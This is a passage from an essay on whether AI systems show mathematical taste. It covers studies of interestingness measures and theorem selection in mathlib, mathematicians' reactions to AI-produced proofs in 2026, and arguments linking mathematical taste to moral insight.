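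Bengio and Whitammer also suggest that useful theorems are often surprising. Before trying to prove a statement, a program could estimate the probability p that it is true, and give priority to statements it is unsure about. The usual measure of uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.08 when p is 0.99. But an uncertain statement isn't always useful. Someone who hasn't looked up the trillionth digit of π would give a probability of 0.5 that it is even, and knowing the answer helps to prove almost nothing.

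The essay reports no experiments, and Bengio and Whitammer admit that nobody can calculate how well a library summarises all provable statements. They suggest looking instead at how, and how often, people use a theorem. A harder problem is that nearly all provable statements are dull, so the best summary of them might not contain much that mathematicians care about. We could give more weight to statements that people find interesting, but Bengio and Whitammer hope for a measure that doesn't need human judgments of interest. One test they propose, predicting which statements in part of mathlib are provable, still relies on human judgment because people chose what went into mathlib.

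### FERMAT

Tsoukalas and colleagues use a computer search to find the measure of interestingness itself. Their system, FERMAT, starts with a few definitions. At each step it can add a definition, state a conjecture or send a conjecture to an automatic prover. For instance, from "x times z equals y" it can form "there is a number z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. The measure is a short program that scores each concept, and FERMAT uses these scores to choose what to do next.

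A language model writes the scoring programs. Over 64 rounds, the researchers test each program in FERMAT, show the model the most successful ones and ask for new versions. This is a form of an earlier method called FunSearch. In their variant, EvoAbstract, the model also picks out useful pieces of successful programs so that later programs can reuse them.

A scoring program succeeds if it leads FERMAT to rediscover items from a list. The list for number theory contains 180 concepts and statements from an introductory textbook, and the list for a number system with only 27 elements contains 67. The table gives the average number of items that FERMAT found in a 60-second run.

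| How FERMAT scored concepts | Numbers, starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Numbers, starting from basic arithmetic | 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote in one attempt (average) | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

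Starting from arithmetic, the evolved programs did more than twice as well as the best of HR's measures. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch in only one of the three settings, and its results there varied widely between runs. FERMAT found divisibility, powers and primes, but few of the conjectures on the list. Even the best programs could score equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements.

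The reward also limits what the experiment can show. A scoring program gets a point when FERMAT reinvents primes, but nothing when it invents a good concept that isn't in the textbook. So the search found programs that efficiently lead FERMAT to mathematics people already valued, and we don't know whether those programs would also score valuable new concepts highly.

### Asking language models

A language model can also rate mathematics for interest. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings of 12 models with those of 63 crowdworkers who had studied some mathematics at college. The crowdworkers saw problems from American school competitions and altered versions of those problems. They thought about each one for at least a minute, then rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100.

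The models' average ratings matched people's fairly well. The squared correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across models. It was 0.72 between two halves of the human group, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did.

The models did worse at capturing how much people disagreed. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, a model's ratings would have to move along the 100-point scale to reproduce the spread of human ratings. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points, compared with 12.4 for Mistral 7B, the closest model, and 21.2 for GPT-5. Some gap is to be expected, because asking one model 20 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than like polling a crowd. Combining ratings from four models reduced the distance to 9.07.

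More worryingly, most models seemed to treat interest and difficulty as nearly the same thing. The squared correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.47 for individual people but was about 0.9 or more for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone relying on these models to choose problems might therefore get hard problems rather than interesting ones.

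The researchers also asked 48 participants in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad what makes a problem interesting to them. The participants rated the importance of reasons such as a simple and elegant statement, and their ratings of each reason ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers to each question, even when asked 50 times. Only two models, both made by Mistral, reproduced the human pattern well.

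Models also wrote interesting problems, though the researchers had to remove invalid ones. New participants gave the remaining problems from three models average ratings of about 59 to 63. But models predicted poorly which machine-written problems people would like. The best correlation was 0.336, which was not statistically significant. School competitions also differ greatly from research, where an interesting question may have no known answer and take months to understand.

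### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied choices that mathematicians had already made, instead of asking for ratings. The main data were 237,115 theorems in mathlib, with three labels for theorems that people had singled out. The first label covers the 3,205 theorems that contributors identified as main results in the notes at the top of their files. The second covers theorems on four curated lists, including a famous list of 100 theorems and an undergraduate curriculum. The third covers 1,684 theorems that have a name in the notes, such as Fermat's little theorem. Few theorems have more than one label.

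Gangloff then calculated 15 features of each theorem that are available as soon as someone has proved it. Some describe the statement, including its length, the number of assumptions it spells out and how surprising its wording is to a language model. Others describe the proof, including its length compared with the statement, the longest chain of earlier results beneath it and the range of subfields it draws on. Each feature is a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so that algebra competes only with algebra. A theorem's score is a weighted sum,

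score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₅f₁₅,

where the f's are the features and the w's are weights. For each label, a standard statistical method called logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the theorems people singled out from the rest.

The test of the scores is their AUROC, the probability that a theorem with the label scores higher than one without it from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gangloff always tested the weights on files not used to fit them.

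| Theorems ranked by | Main results | Lists | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features available before later use | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| The 15 features and the judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

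No single feature did as well as the combination. Later use did particularly badly, and adding it to the 15 features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. This counts against using later use as a proxy, as Bengio and Whitammer suggested. For example, mathematicians constantly use the fact that x + 0 = x, but they don't consider it a great theorem.

The judge, a 2024 model much weaker than today's best, rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. When also given the proof, it did about as well as the features on main results and names, and better on lists. Gangloff thinks this is because the model has learned the canon, meaning the results that people teach and survey.

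These scores are good, but a mathematician relying on them would still have a lot to read. An AUROC of 0.783 means that, on average, a main result ranks below about 22% of the other theorems in its subfield. If there were 10,000 other theorems, about 2,200 would rank above it.

### Shared taste and personal taste

Gangloff split each group's weights into a part that all three groups share and a part of its own. The shared weights alone ranked main results with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.783 when the group's own part was added. Since guessing gives 0.5, the share of the group's signal that the shared weights keep is

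(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258 / 0.283 ≈ 0.91,

or about 91%. For lists it is 99%, and for names 98%.

These figures probably overstate the agreement slightly, because the shared weights were partly fitted to each group's own choices. In a harder test, which ranks main results with weights learned only from names, the AUROC is 0.706, which keeps about 73% by the same formula. The groups seem to value many of the same things, but not quite as uniformly as the 91% figure would imply.

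The shared weights give higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on long chains of earlier results and draw on several subfields. These features fit some philosophers' accounts of depth. Theorems that differ from earlier ones also score higher.

Weights fitted to a single subfield ranked its main results slightly worse than weights fitted to all of mathlib, although Gowers's two cultures might lead us to expect combinatorialists and geometers to value different things. One reason may be that each subfield has fewer theorems to learn from. The features may also be too crude to detect such a difference. None of them records whether a proof teaches a technique that people can use elsewhere, which is what Gowers valued in Erdős's argument about groups of acquaintances.

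Individuals do have their own tastes, but the effect is small. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors and treated the results stated in their introductions as the ones they had singled out. Gangloff then split each author's papers in half and estimated from each half how the author's weights differed from everyone's. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the settings, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors and 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from an author's main field. Accounting for personal taste improved the AUROC by only 0.008.

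The shared weights also worked for some choices in two other libraries of formal proofs. In one, Metamath, they ranked the famous 100 theorems almost as well as weights fitted to that library. They did worse than guessing on results with names like "commutative law", which are mostly elementary. Gangloff points out that agreement among people with the same mathematical culture shows only that a judgment is intersubjective. Gangloff says that finding the same agreement in more communities makes the judgment "more objective", but these communities all consist of people doing mathematics today.

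### Papers, variants and definitions

The features did much worse on ordinary research papers. Gangloff collected 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018 and tried to predict which results their authors would state in the introduction. Predictions from features of the statements alone had an AUROC of 0.529, barely better than guessing. Predictions from features of the proofs reached 0.626, and the judge reached 0.669. Informal proofs leave out many of the links to earlier results that Lean records, so the most useful information is often missing.

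Choosing between versions of the same theorem is also difficult. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². A dull special case is that the first 2n odd numbers add up to 4n², and a dull weakening is that the first n add up to at least n². Gangloff had a language model write variants like these for 1,467 theorems and tested whether the features could pick out the original.

At first they chose the original 62% of the time once trivial variants were removed, compared with 26% for guessing. But this success came from features that measured how predictable a statement was from the preceding text in the file, which the file's author had written to lead up to the original. Without those features, the system chose correctly in 33% of the full groups, compared with 21% for guessing. Even this small advantage seems to have come from learning how the language model wrote its variants. When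 Gangloff left special cases out of the training and also removed features that gave away how a variant was made, the system preferred the original to a special case only 16% of the time.

Definitions were even harder to predict. Contributors to mathlib had marked 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main ones. The features available in advance predicted these with an AUROC of 0.609, compared with 0.677 for later use and 0.549 for the judge. Gangloff tried to predict which definitions that existed in July 2024 would be among the most used about two years later. A definition's form added nothing to the prediction beyond how much people already used it. This is what we would expect if Tappenden is right that a definition's value shows in its consequences. Someone who read only Dedekind's two conditions for an ideal would have had little reason to expect how much algebra would depend on them.

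### Interest or prominence?

One objection is that people single out theorems for reasons other than interest. A famous author's result is more likely to get a name. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach, and authors may cite a dull lemma because they need it. Gangloff accepts these examples and adds that an interesting result can go unnoticed in a paper that few people read.

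Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different labels. Fame influences which results get names, but it shouldn't decide which results contributors list at the top of a file, so a pattern found in all the labels probably has another cause. The features also exclude authors and dates, and the language models aren't given theorem names. Fame that is unrelated to the features would make the predictions less accurate but wouldn't bias the weights. Surveys would avoid some of these problems, but surveys are small, and people's answers may not match their behaviour.

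The language models might still have recognised famous theorems from their wording. To check this, Gangloff collected 1,418 papers that appeared after the models' release. If memory explained the models' success, they should have done worse on these papers. Both the judge and the features did better, apparently because the copies of the newer papers were more complete.

This is a good answer to the worry about fame, but convention is harder to rule out. People often organise a file or a paper so that its lemmas lead up to a main theorem. That theorem then rests on a longer chain of results than its neighbours, however interesting it is. This convention is related to one of the most important features, so it could affect the weights. It helps that long chains also predict lists and names, which don't depend on how someone arranged a file. Gangloff suggests asking experts to compare matched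 pairs of theorems, which would test the point more directly.

By contrast, Gangloff holds that if mathematicians single out results in a fashionable area because they currently find it interesting, the labels measure the right thing, since interest is relative to a group of people at a particular time. This view is consistent, but it means that we can't use the method to judge whether the fashion is any good. A system trained in the 1890s on the choices of mathematicians like Hermite would presumably have learned to rank functions without derivatives near the bottom.

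### Copying taste and improving it

It is easiest to show that a machine can copy present taste, and machines now do this moderately well. Models match people's average ratings of competition problems, and both features and judges can often identify the theorems that mathematicians have singled out. They still have trouble with new definitions and with close variants of a theorem.

Predicting later selections is harder. Gangloff trained the system on mathlib's lists as they stood on four dates in 2024 and 2025, then used it to rank the theorems that were not yet on them. It predicted later additions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, and the judge did slightly better. But the additions included results that had been famous for decades, such as Roth's theorem, the special case of Szemerédi's theorem for progressions of three numbers. So these results mostly show that a machine can predict which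 classics curators will add next.

Citations are a better test because they show which results other mathematicians later singled out in their own work. Gangloff took 4,244 papers and tried to predict which of their numbered results later papers would cite. The features and the judge together had an AUROC of 0.601. The authors' own choices did better, with an AUROC of 0.625. These choices were whether to put a result in the introduction and whether to call it a theorem or a lemma. So machines have predicted which results later papers cite, but only weakly.

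A machine would improve on experts if it disagreed with them and later turned out to be right. None of these studies has shown this. The closest evidence is that adding the features and the judge to the authors' choices raised the AUROC for citations by 0.025, so they provided information that those choices lacked. But the authors had not been trying to predict citations, and might have matched the combined system if asked to rank their results carefully. A proper test would be to have experts and machines record predictions about the same new ideas, then wait to see which prove fruitful.

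A machine could also change experts' minds, as has happened in chess. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, an essay about how mathematicians develop taste, describes how DeepMind's program AlphaZero revived kinds of sacrifice that strong players had dismissed as unsound. Top players studied its games and changed their taste, with good reason, because the sacrifices helped AlphaZero win. Mathematics has no equivalent of winning a game, so a machine would have to offer something else that experts could check, such as a solution to an old problem or a link between two fields.

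None of the studies of interest measures tested whether a machine's ratings changed a mathematician's mind. Even if ratings did change minds, the reason might be the machine's reputation. Pure mathematicians rated a proof more highly when they knew that it came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, and a machine with a strong reputation could influence them in the same way. Researchers could check for this by giving mathematicians the machine's reasons without revealing their source.

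## Has AI's success at proof brought good judgment with it?

We can test a machine's taste by asking it to rate theorems, but it might also show taste in the proofs it finds. In his Toronto talk *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, Gowers argued that being good at proving statements is closely tied to knowing which are worth proving. He expected a program that can't tell interesting statements from boring ones to be extremely limited in what it can prove. If he is right, AI's successes at proof in 2026 are evidence that it has good judgment too.

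Gowers was responding to an essay on automation by Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, who asked what makes a statement interesting and how that might change. Gowers disagreed with people who expect computers to be good at proofs but to lack any aesthetic sense, so that humans will have to tell them what to prove. He and Venkatesh both argued that a statement's interest depends partly on objective features of how it fits into the rest of mathematics, which computers could learn to recognise. Gangloff picked out mathlib's main theorems from such features, which gives this some support. But if what counts as interesting can change, a machine that learns from existing mathematics may learn a standard that its own proofs are making out of date.

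### Judging steps and judging goals

Proving theorems takes some judgment because there are often too many routes to try them all. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten plausible things to try at each. That makes 10²⁰ routes, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time. But if the original computer could narrow the ten options to two at each step, about a million routes would remain.

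This is judgment about what will help reach a given goal, which differs from judgment about whether the goal is worth reaching. Frey needed judgment about means to see that an elliptic curve might help with Fermat's Last Theorem, while Gauss was judging the goal itself when he decided the theorem had little interest for him.

Success at proof and good judgment are probably connected. A lemma that helps with many different problems is likely to be interesting in its own right, as Kummer's ideal numbers were. A program that learned to look for such lemmas would learn something about which mathematics is worth having. This seems to be the best case for Gowers's argument, but it assumes that programs need to learn this to succeed.

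### What Gowers saw in August

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Gowers had once worked on one of them. Suppose we draw a coloured line between every pair of people at a party and want no triangle to have all its sides the same colour. Two colours are enough for five people, if we place them at the corners of a pentagon and use one colour for the sides and the other for the diagonals.

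With k colours, we can manage a party of 2ᵏ people. We split them into two equal groups, use one colour for every line between the groups, and repeat this inside each group with the remaining colours. When k is even, splitting them into five groups and using the pentagon pattern works for 5^(k/2) people, or about 2.24ᵏ. OpenAI's model showed that the size of the largest possible party eventually exceeds bᵏ for any fixed number b. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected anyone to solve the problem in his lifetime.

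Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the ten results extraordinarily impressive. But he noticed that in almost all of the most famous problems language models had solved, the answer was an example or counterexample, such as a way to colour the lines between guests at a party. He doubted that models are especially suited to statements that something exists, because nearly all mathematical work involves finding things with particular properties. He suspected that the pattern came from differences in how people and machines search.

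Gowers listed eight ways to look for an example. Some reward wide knowledge and speed, such as trying all the standard examples or choosing an object at random, as Erdős did with his coin tosses. Others need a sense of whether an approach is making progress. One of these is to make a guess, work out why it fails and use the reason to make a better guess, which wastes time if the guesses aren't improving. Gowers calls this sense a "nose" for progress, and he had the impression that models did not yet have it to the same extent as people. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, he often got the reply that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. He found this promising at first, but no longer did after it had happened five times without obvious progress.

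Other experts were often amazed that a model had solved a problem, then decided that its approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with the right small hint. Gowers suggested two reasons why models might not develop a sense of which approaches are promising. Models learn from polished proofs that leave out the dead ends, and a machine that can explore many dead ends has less need to avoid them. He wondered whether penalising models for dead ends during training would help.

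These observations count against the strongest version of his Toronto argument. By his estimate, the models were worse than people at judging their own progress, yet they had solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In September he wrote that models could clearly prove interesting theorems without the insights his Cambridge group had hoped to get from studying how humans prove them.

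But the models can't have been guessing blindly. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial map changes all small volumes by the same factor, another polynomial map can undo it, as (x, y) → (x − y², y) undoes (x, y) → (x + y², y). An AI model found a counterexample in July. Anyone can check it by calculating the factor and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, but Tao thought a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that the model combined a kind of learned intuition with extensive search.

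Gowers expected models to keep improving quickly, and said he would be confident they had caught up if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem generalises a question about the card game Set, whose 81 cards have four features with three possibilities each. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is the same on all of them or different on all of them, and at most 20 cards can be chosen without including a set. The cap-set problem asks for this maximum when there are n features, and so 3ⁿ cards. Before 2016, the best upper limit was smaller than 3ⁿ by a factor of only slightly more than n. A short and completely unexpected argument reduced the limit to about 2.76ⁿ, and other mathematicians rushed to find out what else the technique could do.

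### Seventeen million lines

November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a natural case for Gowers's test. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single line. It gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof in a four-page note. Alpöge had found it with Claude and released it only as Lean code.

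Claude did not choose the problem. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta* report that Alpöge guided Claude through repeated attempts over several months. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) says that AI systems tackle such problems by running many attempts in parallel, with some agents supervising others and abandoning dead ends. This takes something like the nose that Gowers described. But Alpöge's judgment also helped, and it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge and how much to Claude.

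OpenAI's October release makes it easier to separate success at proof from good judgment. It contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In those single-prompt cases nobody steered the model after the prompt, so it must have made most of the choices that led to each proof.

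People still supplied the problems. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, says that models can now solve some difficult problems when given a prompt such as one to solve problem X, perhaps by building on Y and Z, and not to give up. Whoever writes such a prompt has decided that X is worth solving and may also have guessed that Y and Z will help. That guess could be the small hint that Gowers's experts had in mind.

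The model made progress on about 9% of the problems on OpenAI's list. Which problems these were depended on what the model could do, not on which mattered most. Mathematicians and other scholars described a similar danger in June 2026 in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They feared that research questions might get priority because they suit automation, rather than because experts consider them significant.

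It is too early to know how many new ideas the Riemann proof contains. Alpöge estimates that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, and nobody has read all the code. Pagel thinks it almost certainly contains new connections between parts of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

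Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has begun to extract a readable argument. Two days after the announcement, he posted a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, which bounds a certain sum over powers of primes. It then reduces this inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. Readers can therefore see the outline of the argument, but not yet why its central part is true.

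Experts have learned more about where the ideas behind another result came from. In September the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, working with Alpöge, announced that in certain equations for fluids without viscosity, a suitable outside force can make a smooth flow develop infinite values. AI has played a large part in work on such problems. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to ideas of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. This doesn't show that the AI lacked judgment, because recognising which existing ideas will solve a problem is also a skill, and Wiles too relied on other people's ideas, including Frey's and Ribet's.

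The Riemann proof is very significant, whether or not it explains anything. For a century mathematicians have proved theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the condition. But almost nobody doubted the hypothesis, since computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros. Many people hoped to learn from a proof why it was true. Torres points out that the checks in Lean don't explain this, and Pagel considers most of OpenAI's results unintelligible to humans.

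So the proof can't yet pass or fail Gowers's test. It may contain a technique as surprising as the one for the cap-set problem, but somebody has to find and understand that technique before other mathematicians can use it. By Inglis and Mejía-Ramos's standard, the proof has so far explained very little, though by Steiner's it might already be explanatory.

### Who makes the definitions?

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis, a former research mathematician, describes a result whose proof was the easy part. He considers this result, Theorem 0.5, his second best. He knew it was true as soon as he thought of it, and knew the proof would be straightforward. The hard part was suspecting that some such theorem existed and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, which did much more for his reputation.

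A machine that could only prove the statements people gave it would have been little help with the hard part of Theorem 0.5. But finding definitions depends partly on solving problems. Bessis quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but thinks mathematicians can't find the right ones "by pure thought". He thinks they have to notice which problems need a new concept. Machines that solve many problems might therefore have many chances to find good definitions, if they looked for them.

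In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten research questions to test AI systems, in a project called First Proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Bessis quotes, thought the systems had solved between six and eight of them when all attempts were combined. Litt observed that human authors often invent useful objects and terms as they write their solutions, while the models "usually just plow ahead". This makes sense if a model only has to answer one question, since a concept that would help someone else with another question wouldn't improve its answer.

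People who maintain mathlib face a similar problem. The AI company Math Inc produced 200,000 lines of Lean code that verified Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Many people who formalize mathematics were unhappy with it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich uses "canonization" to mean turning a one-off formal proof into part of a library, which often involves changing the definitions and sometimes the theorem. Bessis thought the leading models could do almost none of this when he wrote his essay, some months before the Riemann proof.

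He also suggests that models might solve so many problems without new concepts because existing mathematics contains an enormous "Overhang" of unnoticed connections. One mathematician states a problem, another invents a concept for a different purpose, and nobody notices that the concept solves the problem. A human reads perhaps a few hundred papers out of millions, while a model can learn from nearly all of them. Bessis once discovered that his own most original idea was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant field. A model might have found the equivalence before he knew where his work was leading.

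If Bessis is right, a model could prove many important theorems by using up good judgments that people made earlier. But the Overhang is hard to measure, and one could describe many human breakthroughs as connections between existing ideas. Huh's proof of Read's conjecture, for example, applied algebraic geometry to a question about colouring graphs.

The best evidence of good judgment about definitions would be a concept from a machine that mathematicians adopted for their own purposes. Some results from the autumn may lead to this. Mathematicians have already re-proved OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, so they have taken up a machine's result, though not necessarily a concept. Rubinstein's guide describes the objects that the Riemann proof constructs, and number theorists could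 try to use these elsewhere. In physics, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity on 25 November after working closely with GPT-6 Astra for months, Pagel reports. This is a new theory rather than an answer to a yes-or-no question, but Chandrasekaran shared the work of making it, and physicists have barely had time to examine it.

A few weeks is very little time to judge a definition. Mathematicians took decades to adopt Grassmann's outer product, so we shouldn't expect many to have adopted a concept from October by December, however good it is. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a report in which the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects human expertise to remain essential for identifying promising questions. This is a forecast, and the results of 2026 don't establish that machines couldn't supply the questions, mainly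 just that people have been doing so.

### The medallists' declaration

By September many mathematicians were worried about how machines would affect the connection between solving problems and understanding them. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration he had signed with 24 other Fields medallists. They accepted that language models could solve major problems in many fields, but argued that the goals of AI companies were severely misaligned with those of mathematicians.

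The medallists described famous problems as landmarks. Solving one certainly required new insights or methods, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The medallists feared that if companies produced answers faster and faster, without isolating the new ideas or crediting earlier ones, solving problems would work against understanding. Similarly, exam marks are a good guide to what students understand only when the students do their own work.

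Bessis had made a related argument earlier in the year, taking his motto from Thurston. He wrote that mathematicians have always created much of their value by inventing concepts, but have given jobs and prizes to the people who proved theorems. This worked because theorems are easy to evaluate and concepts are hard, and because a person could hardly solve a major problem without a conceptual advance. He thought AI had broken the link between solving major problems and making conceptual advances. He imagined a laboratory spending billions of dollars on a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could understand. He didn't expect exactly this to happen, but the real proof appeared within the year and was more than eight times as long.

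If the medallists and Bessis are right, we can't infer from the problems a machine has solved that it has good taste, even where we could reasonably infer this about a person. A person who had solved 372 open problems would almost certainly know a lot about which problems and ideas were worth pursuing.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed with much of the declaration, including its claim that people learn from working on a problem even if they don't solve it. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He discovered that taking differences repeatedly for nth powers always leads to a constant, n! (the product 1 × 2 × … × n). This didn't prove Fermat's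 theorem, but it helped him when he met the subject later.

He didn't sign mainly because he didn't fully accept that solving problems is only a means to understanding. As he had argued in his essay on the two cultures, some mathematicians want to understand things in order to solve problems. He worried that the declaration implied that these people, himself included, had the wrong temperament. If solving a problem can be worthwhile in itself, then AI has achieved one of the goals of mathematics, and not only a misleading proxy for them. But a problem solver still needs taste to decide which problems to work on.

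Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, was more critical in his response, part of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepted that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before, for example when mathematicians began to use computers in proofs. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. In his view, large numbers of machine proofs may usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding. He compared this to navigation, where finding longitude was once a major scientific challenge and nobody now regrets the convenience of GPS.

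The comparison works well for people who want to use a theorem, as a sailor wants to know where the ship is. It works less well for people who want to know why the theorem is true, because a list of positions doesn't teach anyone astronomy. Nguyen also leaves mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding, so the argument doesn't suggest that machines' success at proof has made human judgment unnecessary.

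M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, agreed with the medallists about understanding but thought they had blamed the wrong people. Universities and journals had rewarded mathematicians for producing papers long before AI became good at it. He thought the medallists should have used their influence to change those rewards.

### A kind of taste with a score

AI systems have done better than human experts on one test of research taste. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. Every model used the same agent, so differences in programming skill couldn't affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. For instance, if the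 best expert needed 230 hours of computing to reach a result, the model would need about 100. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is strong evidence that machines can learn to judge which experiment to try next. That skill is closer to the nose that Gowers found lacking in August than to taste in problems, because the researchers chose the eight tasks and the results showed how well each experiment had worked. Mathematicians could run a similar test by giving experts and models the same unsolved problem and the same number of attempts, then comparing how far each got. A model that did well would have learned to avoid dead ends, the skill Gowers suggested rewarding.

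The choice of problem would be much harder to score. Mathematicians can agree about how quickly a model proved a theorem and still disagree about whether it was worth proving. Researchers could wait to see whether others used the theorem, but Gangloff found that later use is a poor guide to which theorems mathematicians single out. They could instead reward a model for proposing problems that mathematicians go on to study. But a famous model could make its choices popular, as Hilbert did, and the score would then reward influence as well as taste.

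## Is mathematical taste a better precedent for moral insight than proof?

Moral judgments, like judgments about which mathematical problems are worth solving, are hard to score. So good mathematical taste in AI might be better evidence of its prospects for moral insight than its success at proof has been. But there is a serious argument for looking at how AI does on questions with checkable answers.

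### Two rival arguments

The argument for taste goes like this:

1. AI systems have succeeded at proof, where a checker can detect their errors.
2. No agreed procedure can settle whether a moral judgment is right when someone makes it.
3. No agreed procedure can settle judgments of depth, elegance or significance when someone makes them either.
4. Success in one subject is a better precedent for success in another if both have a checker or both lack one.
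5. So good mathematical taste in AI would be a better precedent for moral insight than success at proof.

Premise 4 is the weakest, because two subjects can lack a checker for different reasons. Nobody can settle today which horse will win tomorrow's race or whether a new joke is funny, but a talent for betting is a poor sign of a sense of humour. The race, at least, will have a result tomorrow.

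The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, describes a plan by Carl Shulman that relies on the opposite idea. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to form beliefs in different ways. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, for example, while another preferred simple theories. Developers would find out which systems did best in subjects like mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask those systems about ethics. The argument behind the plan is roughly this:

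1. We can find out which methods of reasoning do best on verifiable questions.
2. The methods that do best on verifiable questions are likely to do best on unverifiable ones.
3. Moral questions are unverifiable.
4. So the methods that do best on verifiable questions are likely to do best on moral ones.

Premise 2 is the weakest here. Bentham's Bulldog supports it by comparing AI with people. Evolution did not select our ancestors for philosophy, but it gave them a general ability to reason that turned out to be useful for philosophy too. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, and that a system with the wrong moral intuitions might never correct them. Suppose two systems answer every scientific question correctly, but one cares about animal suffering and the other doesn't. They would score the same on all of Shulman's tests, so the tests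 would give us no reason to prefer either one's view of farming.

There is some evidence about whether ability carries over. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 hand-rated critiques of short arguments about ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects. One of the arguments is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

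A weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique is that the second premise is really a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the weak critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the better one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the weak critique 0.9 for strength.

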